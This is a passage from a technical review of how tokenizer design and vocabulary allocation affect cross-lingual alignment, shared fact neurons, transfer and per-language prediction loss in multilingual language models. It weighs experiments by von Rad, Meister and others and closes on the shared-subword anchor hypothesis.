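If switching off the German neurons lowers the log-likelihood by 7, switching off the English ones lowers it by 6, and switching off the neurons for a different fact lowers it by 5 in both cases, the CTR is $(6-5)/(7-5) = 0.5$. Half of the damage specific to this fact carries over from English to German. Without the subtraction, the ratio would be a misleading 0.86. The correction is large in the real data too, since switching off the neurons for a different fact caused drops of 3 to 7 units, compared with at most 0.02 for 100 random neurons.

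For Arabic, the CTR rose from 0.10 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.33 with the two-language tokenizer. It rose from 0.34 to 0.56 for French and from 0.51 to 0.61 for German, but showed little systematic change for Chinese. Sharing stayed higher for German and French than for Arabic and Chinese.

In German, the ratio rose because its denominator fell. With better tokenizers, switching off neurons from either language did less damage, but the damage from the German neurons shrank more. The German increase therefore doesn't mean that English neurons became more important for German answers. A second measure, which doesn't use this ratio, also supports greater sharing. It counts how many of the top 100 neurons the two languages have in common and subtracts the overlap expected for unrelated facts. The fair tokenizer increased this overlap by 0.047 for Arabic, 0.031 for French and 0.025 for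 German, but by only 0.001 for Chinese. The pattern was similar with the top 50, 200 or 500 neurons.

### Does English help more with a better tokenizer?

If alignment lets one language use what a model learns from another, a better tokenizer should also make English training text more useful for German or Arabic. Von Rad and colleagues tested this by comparing a bilingual model with a monolingual one that had seen the same number of tokens in the target language. They measured each model's loss $L$ in bits per byte, so that the number of tokens per word doesn't distort the comparison:

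$$\text{BTS}^{\text{loss}} = \frac{L^{\text{mono}} - L^{\text{bi}}}{L^{\text{mono}}}$$

BTS stands for bilingual transfer score. If a French-only model has a loss of 0.80 on French and the English–French model has a loss of 0.79, the score is $0.01/0.80 = +1.25\%$. A negative score means that adding the second language increased the loss. Longpre and colleagues had instead counted how many tokens a bilingual model needs to match the monolingual model's loss, but that number is undefined if the bilingual model never reaches that loss.

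The table shows the average score over the four language pairs, after about 11 billion tokens in the target language.

| Languages in the tokenizer | From English into the other language | From the other language into English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Transfer into the other languages did not improve as vocabulary allocation increased. It was best with the starved tokenizer, though the differences could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.42$). Transfer into English was slightly better on average with the tokenizers with fewer languages, but the evidence for a benefit is weak ($p = 0.07$).

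The choice of language mattered more than the choice of tokenizer. With every tokenizer, training with English helped French the most, made little difference to German, and hurt Arabic and Chinese. So the gap between scripts can't be only a result of giving Arabic and Chinese too few vocabulary entries. But with only two languages on each side, it could reflect language family as much as script. The larger study by Longpre and colleagues found mean scores of −0.23 for language pairs with a shared script and −0.39 for other pairs, and a separate benefit from sharing a language family. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

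The better tokenizer helped even though the score didn't change. It lowered the loss of both the monolingual and the bilingual models, but the difference between them stayed about the same. The fair tokenizer also generally raised accuracy on seven multilingual benchmarks, by an average of 5.2 points in German and 2.3 in English.

The experiment could also have missed a small gain in transfer. Each tokenizer's average transfer score into the other languages has a 95% confidence interval of about half a percentage point either way, which is as large as the average score (−0.55%). The comparison may also slightly favour the starved tokenizer, because transfer generally shrank as training went on, and a starved model has been trained on less text after the same number of tokens. This bias is probably small, since the scores had levelled off by 8 to 10 billion tokens.

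Transfer on tasks might differ from transfer in prediction loss. The researchers also calculated a score from benchmark accuracy, but it varied so much between training checkpoints that they relied on the loss. They plot the accuracy-based score only for the starved tokenizer, so it can't show whether a better tokenizer helps.

The consistency of the models' answers across languages also changed little during training. For German and French, it had already reached about 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens. It rose by only 0.04 to 0.07 for Arabic and Chinese, while representation alignment kept improving.

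### A better tokenizer or just a better model?

Models with better tokenizers predict text better, and better models may align their languages more, whatever made them better. Training on more text explains only a small part of their lower loss. When the researchers compared monolingual models trained on equal amounts of text, the fair tokenizer's advantage shrank from 0.034 to 0.028 bits per byte in Arabic and from 0.021 to 0.017 in English.

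To separate the tokenizer from the quality of the model, they took 80 checkpoints of the bilingual models and fitted an equation that can be written as

$$y = a_{\text{pair}} + \beta \log v + \gamma\, q$$

The outcome $y$ is alignment or one of the sharing measures, $v$ is the share of the vocabulary that serves the partner language, and $q$ is the model's quality, measured by loss and by factual accuracy. Each language pair has its own intercept $a_{\text{pair}}$. If the tokenizer helped only by making the model better, $\beta$ would fall to zero once the equation includes quality. For comparison, the researchers also fitted the equation with the number of training tokens in place of $q$.

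| Outcome | $\beta$ at equal training tokens | $\beta$ at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (MEXA) | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.26 |
| Overlap of fact neurons | 0.028 | 0.016 to 0.020 |
| Causal transfer rate | 0.116 | 0.055 to 0.077 |

At equal quality, about three quarters of the effect on alignment remains, as does roughly half to two thirds of the effect on shared neurons. All the confidence intervals exclude zero, but they are probably too narrow because the 80 checkpoints come from 16 training runs, and checkpoints from the same run resemble one another.

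The researchers also compared pairs of checkpoints with nearly equal factual accuracy. The CTR was still higher with the fair tokenizer, by 0.12 for Arabic and about 0.055 for German and French, but Chinese showed no gain. They describe these controls as a robustness check, not as proof.

### What the earlier alignment could mean

With a worse tokenizer, translations reach a similar level of alignment, but at a later layer. This fits the argument that joining word fragments takes up layers that the model could otherwise use to represent meaning.

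But MEXA can't rule out that fragmentation also weakens meaning. It records only whether the right translation ranks first. Once that is true for nearly every sentence, the score can't rise further and could miss a weaker representation in layers 9 to 15. The languages shared fewer fact neurons when the model used the starved tokenizer, even at the end of training, which suggests that some weakening does occur.

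Busigin and Pinter found that models with rotary positions join the pieces of two-token words within about five layers, so the models here probably finish joining most words well before layer 10. The shift from layer 13 to layer 10 therefore doesn't show that the model spends three fewer layers joining tokens. A delay in joining may carry over into later steps, or the larger tokens may help the model in some other way.

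A MEXA sentence vector is an average over every token, so fragments dilute it, and this could exaggerate the effect in the early layers. Comparing ranks makes the problem less serious than a fixed similarity threshold would. Repeating the test with only the last token of each sentence would show how much of the gain depends on averaging.

Vocabulary overlap is a further complication. A tokenizer for two languages gives German more entries, but it may also raise or lower the number of tokens German shares with English. Longer tokens can add to the overlap when they are whole words used in both languages, such as "Hotel", or reduce it when they replace short fragments that occurred in both. An increase in shared tokens could have helped to align German with English. This explanation is less likely for Arabic, which had the largest gain in neuron overlap but shares little with English apart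 from digits, punctuation and foreign names.

The logit lens results also have a weakness, because an answer that is one token under the fair tokenizer may appear only as an ambiguous first piece under the starved one. The model may need more layers to predict that piece even if it has already formed the concept. Comparing only answers that both tokenizers keep as one token would remove this difference.

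Each combination of tokenizer and languages had only one training run, so some differences between individual models could be due to chance. If the tokenizer had no effect, the four results for English and German would still fall in the predicted order one time in 24. The broader pattern is more convincing because it appears in several language pairs. However, all the models have about a billion parameters, and von Rad and colleagues acknowledge that larger models or longer training could give different results.

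### The debate over alignment and transfer

Many researchers have assumed that alignment helps transfer, mostly because the two are correlated. The early evidence comes from encoders, which read a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. To measure transfer, researchers usually train an encoder on a task in English and then test it in other languages. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) found that the similarity between languages inside multilingual BERT had a correlation of 0.76 with transfer in grammatical parsing and 0.47 in recognising names. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) found correlations of up to 0.94 between the alignment of word embeddings and transfer.

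Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, tested the link with four encoders, five languages and five random seeds. They counted a word and its translation as aligned only if the translation was closer to the word than any other word in either language. The correlation between alignment and transfer ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, depending on the task, the layer and whether they measured alignment before or after training on the task.

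Later work found the same link in models that predict the next token. Kargaran and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.90 between MEXA scores and task performance across languages. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) found that the overlap of active neurons between languages correlated with transfer between them during BLOOM's training.

More training could explain all of these correlations. A language with more training text tends to have both better alignment and better scores, and a model tends to improve on both as it trains for longer. To find out whether alignment causes transfer, researchers have to change the alignment.

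#### Changing the alignment of encoders

Attempts to align a model's representations across languages have had mixed results. In *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?* (2020), multilingual BERT scored an average of 70.1% on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. After training with three alignment methods, it scored 69.7%, 70.0% and 70.5%.

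Gaschi and colleagues had more success with matching words from a bilingual dictionary. They trained a small model, distilmBERT, to label parts of speech in English. Its accuracy in Arabic was 51.0% without extra alignment and 66.8% with it, which beat the 65.1% of a model about five times larger. But they found no significant gain on XNLI for any model. Alignment training helped most where alignment was initially poor.

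Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, studied the cause of such mixed results. They trained the encoder XLM-R to represent translations more similarly in four language pairs, then trained it on two English tasks. Alignment scores did not reliably predict whether accuracy in other languages would rise. They also compared the gradients of the two kinds of training, which are the directions in which each would change the model's weights. For labelling parts of speech, the gradients were often nearly at right angles or even in conflict, so improving alignment did little for the task.

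Veitsman and colleagues' results are less negative than their title suggests. When they trained only a final classifier and left the encoder fixed, sentence-level alignment raised sentence classification accuracy by 0.10 to 0.15 in every language pair, from a baseline of 0.72. When they trained the whole model on the task, accuracy reached 0.88 without alignment, and adding alignment brought no further gain. Alignment may have supplied something that the full model could also learn from the task. Veitsman and colleagues note that they did not account for differences in tokenization.

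#### Alignment without transfer in a board game

The clearest case of alignment without transfer comes from an artificial setting. *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) trained small transformers to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The same games were written in several "languages", each with its own tokens for the 64 squares. The paper then trained a probe to read the board position from the model's internal states in one language and tested it in another. If the probe still works, the two languages share a representation.

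Some of these languages used one to three tokens for each move, much as a tokenizer splits words. The table shows the probe's accuracy when the two languages shared a few tokens.

| Pair of languages | No shared tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use one token per move | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One uses one to three tokens per move | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The split language needed more shared tokens to become aligned, but it eventually reached the same level. This is a small piece of evidence that splitting makes alignment harder even when researchers control the meaning, the "grammar" and the amount of data.

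Hua and colleagues found no transfer between languages even when alignment was high. They first trained models on games that all had the same three opening moves, then fine-tuned them on general games in one language. The models did not improve in the other language, and some got worse. Transfer appeared only when the models read both languages but made their predictions in one shared set of tokens. A shared representation was apparently not enough for transfer when each language had a separate output.

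That suggests one reason for von Rad and colleagues' result. A better tokenizer mainly aligned the early and middle layers, but their transfer score measures how well a model predicts the next piece of German or Arabic text. Those predictions also depend on producing the right words in that language, and the model may learn little about that from English text.

#### Aligning current language models

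Two experiments on larger models support the other side. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 to pick out details from requests, such as a date or a place. They alternated this with training that made a middle layer represent translations more similarly. In 15 languages with no training data for the task, the average F1 score rose from 60.2 to 61.7 for Llama and from 53.5 to 55.3 for Qwen. Languages in non-Latin scripts gained only about 0.5 points.

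Better alignment may not be the reason for these gains. In Llama, the accuracy of finding translations rose from 39.4% to 73.2%, averaged over languages and layers. In Qwen it barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.5%, yet Qwen's score on the task improved slightly more than Llama's.

Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many small networks called experts. They averaged the router's choices over a sentence and trained the model to use the same experts for a sentence as for its English translation. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, this improved average scores in 13 of 14 combinations of model and language and left the other unchanged. The mean gain was 0.9 points.

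Bandarkar and colleagues call this causal evidence that alignment improves multilingual performance. Their method made the model's internal states more similar to those for English, but it also changed which experts the model used, and they note that earlier work found a benefit from changing the experts alone. When they aligned the internal states directly in one of the models, the average score rose from 26.1 to 26.3 in Sinhala and fell from 37.4 to 36.9 in Hungarian. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training helps, but not that it helps by making the internal states more similar.

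These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers mean different things by transfer. Liu and Niehues and Gaschi and colleagues asked whether a model that has learned a task in some languages can do it in others. Von Rad and colleagues asked whether adding English text makes a model better at predicting another language. Improving alignment could help with the first kind of transfer, especially where alignment is poor, without helping with the second.

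The answer may also depend on how much text a language has. Von Rad and colleagues compared their models after each had trained on about 11 billion tokens in the target language, so English could add relatively little. They limited the study to languages with plenty of text so that they could control the quality of the text. English would help much more with Odia or Amharic, which many tokenizers split far more heavily, and a better tokenizer might make a larger difference there.

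## Separating the tokenizer from the language, its script and its data

Von Rad and colleagues could isolate the tokenizer's effect because all five of their languages have plenty of text. The languages that tokenizers split most usually have little text, so a model may do badly in Odia or Amharic because of that shortage rather than the number of tokens it reads.

### Five factors that go together with splitting

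| Factor | Why it goes together with heavy splitting | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Languages with little text usually get few vocabulary entries | The model may know the language badly with any tokenizer |
| Script | Most heavily split languages have non-Latin scripts | A different script may itself reduce sharing with English |
| Bytes per character | Longer characters need more merges to become one token | Equal numbers of bytes hold different amounts of content |
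| Word structure | No vocabulary can hold every form of a word with many endings | The forms may be hard to predict however the tokenizer splits them |
| Text seen in training | A fixed number of tokens covers less text in a heavily split language | A lack of text looks like harm from splitting |

Researchers usually train every model on the same number of tokens, so the tokenizer affects how much text each model is trained on. A model whose tokenizer puts 2 bytes into each Tamil token instead of 4 is trained on half as much Tamil text, and may do worse for that reason alone. Training both models on the same text doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the model with more tokens then uses more computation.

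Counting data in bytes overstates the amount of Odia relative to English. Odia's byte premium is about 2.5, so 1 GB of Odia text contains about as much content as 400 MB of English.

Some measures aren't comparable across languages even when the content is identical. Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, translated 100 million words of English dialogue into Spanish, Chinese and Dutch and trained small models on each version. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would make a prediction equally uncertain, was 2.6 in Spanish and 5.3 in Chinese, a difference they attribute to tokenization. Bits per byte (BPB) avoids this problem when researchers compare tokenizers within one language, but not when they compare languages.

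### Comparing languages and scripts

The easiest approach is to compare languages in existing models. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) measured how 24 tokenizers split text in 15 languages. On a multilingual knowledge test, models scored higher in languages where the tokenizer left more words whole. On English tests, no tokenizer measure predicted scores once Chiu accounted for model size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, scores also improved more with model size in languages where more words were left whole, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

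These results are correlational. All Qwen2.5 models share one tokenizer, so the comparison within that family is between languages, not tokenizers. A developer with more Chinese text will normally use it to train both the tokenizer and the model, so Chinese will have more whole words and better scores even if one doesn't cause the other. Chiu acknowledges this confound.

#### The same sentences in two orthographies

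Writing the same sentences in two orthographies holds the language and content fixed. *The Script Tax* (Dixit and Dixit, 2026) used this method to test two older encoders, multilingual BERT and XLM-R. One orthography took 2.10 to 2.35 tokens per word and the other took 6.73 to 6.85. With the more heavily split orthography, the loss per character was 19.7% higher for multilingual BERT and 47.1% higher for XLM-R, and the models processed 16.5 times fewer sentences per second.

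Dixit and Dixit attribute these differences to the tokenizer, but they didn't control how much text in each orthography the models had trained on. If one orthography was rare, the models would have predicted it badly even with whole-word tokens. The paper doesn't name the language or the scripts, so readers can't check how common each orthography is. The conversion was also unreliable: converting a sentence to the other orthography and back left about 31 errors per 100 characters.

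The size of the numbers is another reason for caution. Multilingual BERT needed 8.06 bits per character in the better orthography, slightly more than the 8 bits needed to pick one of 256 equally likely characters. Either the model had learned very little of the language or there is a problem with the measure. The slowdown is also larger than splitting can easily explain. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input length, which would give a slowdown of at most about 11 times. Karne's Serbian comparison avoids some of these problems because people use both scripts every day, but the token counts for the two scripts differed by only 14%.

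#### Languages with complex words

Agglutinative languages such as Turkish stack suffixes, whereas fusional languages such as English more often express several grammatical features with one ending. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen asked why models usually predict fusional languages better than agglutinative ones.

They first checked that differences in the number of training tokens don't fully explain this gap. They used 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages, with matching numbers of tokens. Even after they accounted for model size and language family, models of agglutinative languages still did worse. Each model had a vocabulary for a single language, so competition between languages for vocabulary entries can't explain the gap. But this comparison used perplexity, which can vary with token length.

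Arnett and Bergen then tested three explanations for the gap. They found no evidence that it arises because tokenizers miss morpheme boundaries, and some evidence that it arises from overall tokenization quality, such as how well the tokenizer compresses text. The gap shrank most when the training sets were the same size after correction for the byte premium. They conclude that differences in dataset size cause the gap and that no language is harder to model because of its word structure.

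The evidence for that conclusion is still partly correlational, because word structure varies with other properties of a language. In the 22 languages of their morpheme test, for example, every fusional language was Indo-European. But their result shows why matching token counts can mislead. A Turkish model may have read much less content than an English model trained on the same number of tokens, and researchers could wrongly blame its weaker performance on complex words.

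### One training recipe with many tokenizers

Training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers removes most of these problems. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) provides 14 such models, with the same architecture, data, training budget and starting weights. It also includes a test of how well models cope with realistic changes to a text in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Any consistent difference between the models must come from the tokenizer. However, the tokenizers are ready-made and differ in many respects at once, so the comparison can't show that the number of tokens causes any such difference.

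Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, training 123 models in total. The main set has 54 models with 1.27 billion parameters, each with its own tokenizer and a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. Each model trained on 9.2 billion tokens from the same 25 GB collection, which contains mathematics, code and text in 31 languages. English makes up 36.9% of the collection, Russian 18.1% and Tamil less than 0.1%. They then measured BPB on the same sentences translated into every language.

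Changing the tokenizer made a measurable difference in all 31 languages, but no tokenizer was best in all of them. Sixteen of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one language. Simple measures of a tokenizer, such as its number of tokens per word, predicted which of two tokenizers would give the lower average BPB in 74% of cases when the measures were averaged over languages, and in 89% when Meister and colleagues used separate values for each language.

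#### Languages with little text are more sensitive

For each language, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of BPB across the 54 tokenizers. This spread tended to be larger for languages with a smaller share of the training text (rank correlation −0.52). The correlation was −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which are written without spaces between words. Chinese had the largest spread, at 0.062. For comparison, retraining a model with a different random seed typically changed a language's BPB by 0.0023.

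This is a correlation across languages, so scarce text may not be the cause. Whether a language uses a Latin or non-Latin script explained 17% of the variation in spread, compared with 8% for its share of the training text (on a logarithmic scale). Neither result was stable when the researchers changed the analysis, and they say they can't separate the effects of script and resources in these 31 languages. Results also varied more between random seeds in languages with little text, which may account for part of the correlation.

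Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text is a more direct test. Meister and colleagues made tokenizers from English alone, from the 6 or 21 languages with the most text, and from all 31. They defined the exclusion penalty for language $\ell$ as

$$P_\ell = \overline{\text{BPB}}_\ell^{\text{ excluded}} - \overline{\text{BPB}}_\ell^{\text{ included}}$$

where each bar is an average over the tokenizers that exclude or include the language. The penalty was positive in all 31 languages. It was largest in Chinese (0.264) and Korean (0.088), and averaged about 0.033 across the languages other than English. It tended to be larger in languages with less training text, but that correlation (−0.33) wasn't statistically significant.

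Part of the penalty arises because the models trained on less text in a language when the tokenizer excluded it, typically 82% as much. The researchers estimated from other training runs that BPB falls by 0.019 to 0.040 each time the natural logarithm of the amount of text rises by 1. Since $\ln 0.82 \approx -0.2$, the missing text would raise BPB by about 0.004 to 0.008, or 10 to 25% of the average penalty. The figure may be higher for languages with little text. Tamil's share of the training text fell by 41% under the English-only tokenizer.

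The rest of the penalty isn't entirely specific to the excluded language either, because narrower tokenizers raised the average BPB across all languages. Moving from the six-language tokenizer to the full one lowered BPB in 30 of the 31 languages, while the change in English was too small to distinguish from random variation.

Meister and colleagues also adjusted the main set's results for the amount of text each model had read. The link between better compression and lower BPB remained significant under only one of their four estimates of the effect of extra text. The link between more tokens per word and higher BPB remained under all four, as did the link with splitting characters across tokens. These are correlations across tokenizers, but they suggest that how a tokenizer splits text matters beyond the amount of text it lets the model read.

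#### What 99.4% of the variance means

Language identity accounted for 99.4% of the variation in BPB across all combinations of tokenizer and language. This might seem to prove that tokenizers hardly matter and that some languages are simply much harder. To see why it doesn't, write the BPB of tokenizer $t$ in language $\ell$ as

$$\text{BPB}_{t,\ell} = \mu + b_\ell + w_{t,\ell}, \qquad \frac{\text{Var}(b)}{\text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(w)} = 0.994$$

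Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_\ell$ is the difference between a language's average and $\mu$, and $w_{t,\ell}$ is the part that varies by tokenizer within the language. The term $b_\ell$ includes everything that stays the same for a language across the 54 models, and much of that is unrelated to linguistic difficulty.

One such constant is the number of bytes in a sentence. The test sentences average 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. If a model needed 160 bits to predict a sentence in each language, its BPB would be 1.29 in Chinese, 1.01 in German and 0.45 in Bengali, although the three are equally hard to predict. The amount and quality of the training text also affect $b_\ell$.

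Any disadvantage that all the tokenizers share also counts as part of a language's identity, such as the harm to Tamil from its rarity in the text most of them learned their vocabulary from. The remaining 0.6% therefore measures how much these particular tokenizers differ from one another, not the tokenizer's share of the gap between languages. A set with more extreme tokenizers would give a higher figure.

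### When more vocabulary makes a language worse

If too few vocabulary entries harm a language, adding more should help it. Meister and colleagues tested this by giving languages with little text a larger share of the tokenizer's training data. They compared five pairs of tokenizers. In each pair, one tokenizer weighted languages in proportion to their available text, and the other gave equal weights to all languages except English. The 15 languages with the smallest proportional weights did worse under equal weights in every pair, by 0.003 to 0.018 BPB.

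They also made a more extreme tokenizer that gave the largest shares to the languages with the least training text. Tamil, which received the most, then needed 38% as many tokens per word as before, but its BPB rose by 0.267, more than in any other language. The model was trained on the same total amount of text as the reference model, so less training text wasn't the cause.

The main experiments repeated their training data two to three times. When the researchers used a larger collection that the models read only once, the rise in Tamil was about half as large:

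| Language | Change in BPB with repeated text | Change without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |
| Average of all 31 | +0.026 | +0.012 |

Without repetition, languages with less training text also no longer showed a larger rise. The smaller number of Tamil tokens explains only a little of the effect. When both models trained on a new mixture with more Tamil text, the difference between the two tokenizers was still 0.233.

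Another possible cause is that some new vocabulary entries were too rare for the model to learn. Such entries were harder to predict, but they could account for at most 13.6% of the rise. Even entries that existed in both tokenizers and were about equally common in training took 1.61 times as many bits with the new tokenizer. The researchers suggest that longer tokens occur in fewer contexts and that repeated text leads the model to overfit those contexts. They haven't tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the half of the rise that remains without repetition.

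Shorter input can therefore come with worse predictions. Across the 54 tokenizers, Tamil had lower BPB when its words were split into more tokens, the reverse of the average pattern.

#### Languages the model has never seen

An even stronger reversal appears in languages missing from the training text. In the related set of models that Meister (2026) analysed in *TokEval*, an increase of one standard deviation in tokens per word went with a BPB about 0.018 higher within the 31 training languages. But in averages over 215 languages, 184 of which were absent from both tokenizer and model training, tokenizers with more tokens per word had lower BPB (rank correlation −0.57 across 29 tokenizers).

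Meister suggests that a tokenizer with no entries for an unseen language splits its text into bytes or other short pieces, for which the model makes cautious predictions. A broader tokenizer produces longer tokens, and the model predicts these as if they belonged to a language it knows. Confident predictions that turn out wrong lead to a high loss. For example, if a model gives each of a character's three bytes a probability of 1/16, its loss on the character is 12 bits. If the same character is one token and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000, the loss is 16.6 bits.

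Both analyses in TokEval are correlational, but an experiment by Meister and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Four tokenizers trained on a much broader collection of languages raised average BPB by 0.20 to 0.42 in 183 languages missing from the model's training text. Vocabulary entries seem to help a language only when the model also has enough text to learn to use them. A low BPB in an unseen language doesn't mean the model understands it.

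#### Making token counts equal

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed byte-pair encoding so that it treats languages more equally. Ordinary BPE counts pairs over the whole collection, which favours languages with the most text. Parity-aware BPE first finds the language with the worst compression on a set of translated sentences:

$$\ell^\star = \arg\min_\ell \frac{\text{length of the text in } \ell}{\text{number of tokens in } \ell}$$

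It then finds the most frequent pair in that language, merges it everywhere and repeats. Measuring length in sentences rather than bytes makes the comparison fair across scripts.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a sentence takes the same number of tokens in every language:

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |c_i - c_j|}{2 n^2 \bar c}$$

Here $c_i$ is the average number of tokens per sentence in language $i$, $n$ is the number of languages and $\bar c$ is the mean of the $c_i$. Three languages that average 20, 30 and 70 tokens per sentence have a coefficient of 0.28. Parity-aware BPE reduced inequality by up to 89%, which would lower a coefficient of 0.28 to 0.03. Models trained with it did about as well as others on 12 multilingual benchmarks.

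The later experiments are less favourable to parity-aware BPE. In a controlled comparison, Meister and colleagues found that it raised average BPB by 0.020, about 17 times the standard deviation between random seeds. In a separate comparison, a version that begins with ordinary merges and limits how often it can favour one language improved on the basic version by 0.008 BPB. In TokEval, a parity-aware tokenizer had the most equal token counts but one of the highest BPBs among the BPE tokenizers trained on the same mixture.

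These findings don't necessarily conflict with the benchmark results. Benchmark accuracy can stay the same while prediction gets slightly worse, especially in small models that guess many answers. On the TokSuite questions, for example, Meister and colleagues' models scored 49% in English but only 30 to 32% in Chinese, Italian and Turkish, where guessing would give 25%. Their scores showed no relation to BPB. Equal token counts make a service's pricing fairer, but they don't reliably show that the model has learned the languages equally well.

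### Why better allocation can still improve alignment

Von Rad and colleagues found that giving a language more vocabulary improved alignment and usually lowered prediction loss, while giving Tamil more tokenizer data raised its loss. The two experiments asked different questions:

| | von Rad and colleagues | Meister and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages in each model | One or two | 31, plus mathematics and code |
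| Text per language | About 15 billion tokens in bilingual models | 17 megabytes of Tamil, normally repeated |
| Vocabulary size | About 65,000 | About 128,000 |
| Change in allocation | From 419 languages to 20, five or two | From proportional shares to equal or inverted ones |
| Main outcome | Alignment, shared neurons and transfer | Prediction loss in each language |

Fifteen billion tokens of Arabic amount to tens of gigabytes of text, roughly a thousand times as much as the Tamil text or more, so the Arabic model had far more chances to learn each new vocabulary entry. The starting tokenizers also differed. Von Rad and colleagues began with one that spread its entries over hundreds of languages that the model would never process, while Meister and colleagues began with one that already matched the model's training text and needed less repair.

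The experiments agree where they overlap. A language with plenty of text but hardly any vocabulary in the tokenizer does worse, as the exclusion penalty for Chinese shows. But more vocabulary does not always help, since Chinese alignment in the bilingual models fell when the tokenizer covered two languages instead of five.

Nobody measured Tamil's alignment with English, so neither result shows how it changed. It could have improved while prediction got worse, since a model can share representations across languages and still choose the wrong next word. Measuring alignment at each layer of the Tamil models would settle this.

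### How much of the gap belongs to the tokenizer

Suppose that $g_{\text{poor}}$ is the gap between two languages with a poor tokenizer and $g_{\text{good}}$ is the gap with a good one. The part of the gap that disappears is

$$\text{tokenizer's share} = \frac{g_{\text{poor}} - g_{\text{good}}}{g_{\text{poor}}}$$

Results from von Rad and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between languages is due to the tokenizer. They measured shared fact neurons with a causal transfer rate. With the 419-language tokenizer, the rate was 0.51 for German and 0.10 for Arabic, a gap of 0.41. With two-language tokenizers, the rates were 0.61 and 0.33, a gap of 0.28. The gap shrank by 0.13, so the tokenizer's share is $0.13/0.41$, or 32%. But the gap between French and Arabic barely changed, from 0.24 to 0.23, which gives a share of only 4%. For transfer from English text, the order of the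 languages stayed the same with every tokenizer, so the share there may be close to zero.

A share can therefore depend heavily on the outcome and the comparison language. Some designs can't provide one at all:

| Design | What stays the same | What it can assign to the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models compared across languages (Chiu) | Nothing reliably | No share, only an association |
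| One text in two orthographies (Dixit and Dixit) | Language and, ideally, content | A joint effect of tokenizer, script and familiarity |
| Separate models for each language (Arnett and Bergen) | Model size and a chosen measure of data | No direct share, but the part due to unequal data |
| New splits in a trained model | Language, text and weights | The harm from an unfamiliar split |
| Identical recipes with new tokenizers (Altıntaş and colleagues, Meister and colleagues) | Language, script and source of the training text | The difference between the tokenizers tested, including the amount of text read |

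Even the best design won't produce one number that holds everywhere, because the effect of a tokenizer depends on the amount of training text. Imagine these gaps in accuracy between English and another language, in percentage points:

| | Poor tokenizer | Good tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Little text | 10 | 9 |
| Plenty of text | 6 | 2 |

Improving both the tokenizer and the data narrows the gap by 8 points. The tokenizer improvement accounts for 1 of those points if developers make it before adding text and 4 if they make it afterward, and both figures are correct measures of its effect. The Tamil results suggest that real languages behave this way, and that a change meant to improve the tokenizer can widen the gap when text is scarce.

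Word structure is harder to separate from the tokenizer than missing vocabulary or a faulty splitting rule. A better tokenizer could fix those two faults, so it makes sense to ask how a model would do without them. But a single Turkish root can have millions of forms, so no practical tokenizer could keep Turkish words as whole as English ones. Asking how much of the gap would remain if Turkish had English token counts is therefore close to asking how a model would do on a different language.

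Artificial copies of a language keep its grammar but give it new tokens, which avoids this problem by removing real differences in word structure. For Turkish itself, researchers can still compare tokenizers that someone could build. They could test whether a model does better when words are split into morphemes than when they are split into the same number of pieces at arbitrary boundaries. That would measure the effect of a particular choice of tokenizer without treating every extra token as a fault.

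## Whether shared subwords help languages share representations

Changing a tokenizer's vocabulary changes how many tokens text in a language is split into, and can also change which tokens two languages share. Von Rad and colleagues didn't separate these effects. The second could matter a great deal, because a token has the same embedding in every language, and many researchers have suspected that shared tokens are what connects a multilingual model's representations of different languages.

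### The anchor hypothesis

Multilingual BERT, an encoder trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, could learn a task in one language and then do it in another. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) suggested that this was because tokens found in every language, such as numbers and web addresses, act as anchors. These tokens would force the tokens around them into a shared space, and the effect would then spread to the rest of the vocabulary.

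A name spelled the same in two languages shows how this could work. English text contains sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", and French text contains "Paris est la capitale de la France". The model uses the same vector for "Paris" in both, and training in either language updates it. The model has to predict "capital" from this vector in English and "capitale" in French, which takes fewer parameters if the two words have similar vectors. Once they do, words that appear near them can also develop similar vectors across the two languages.

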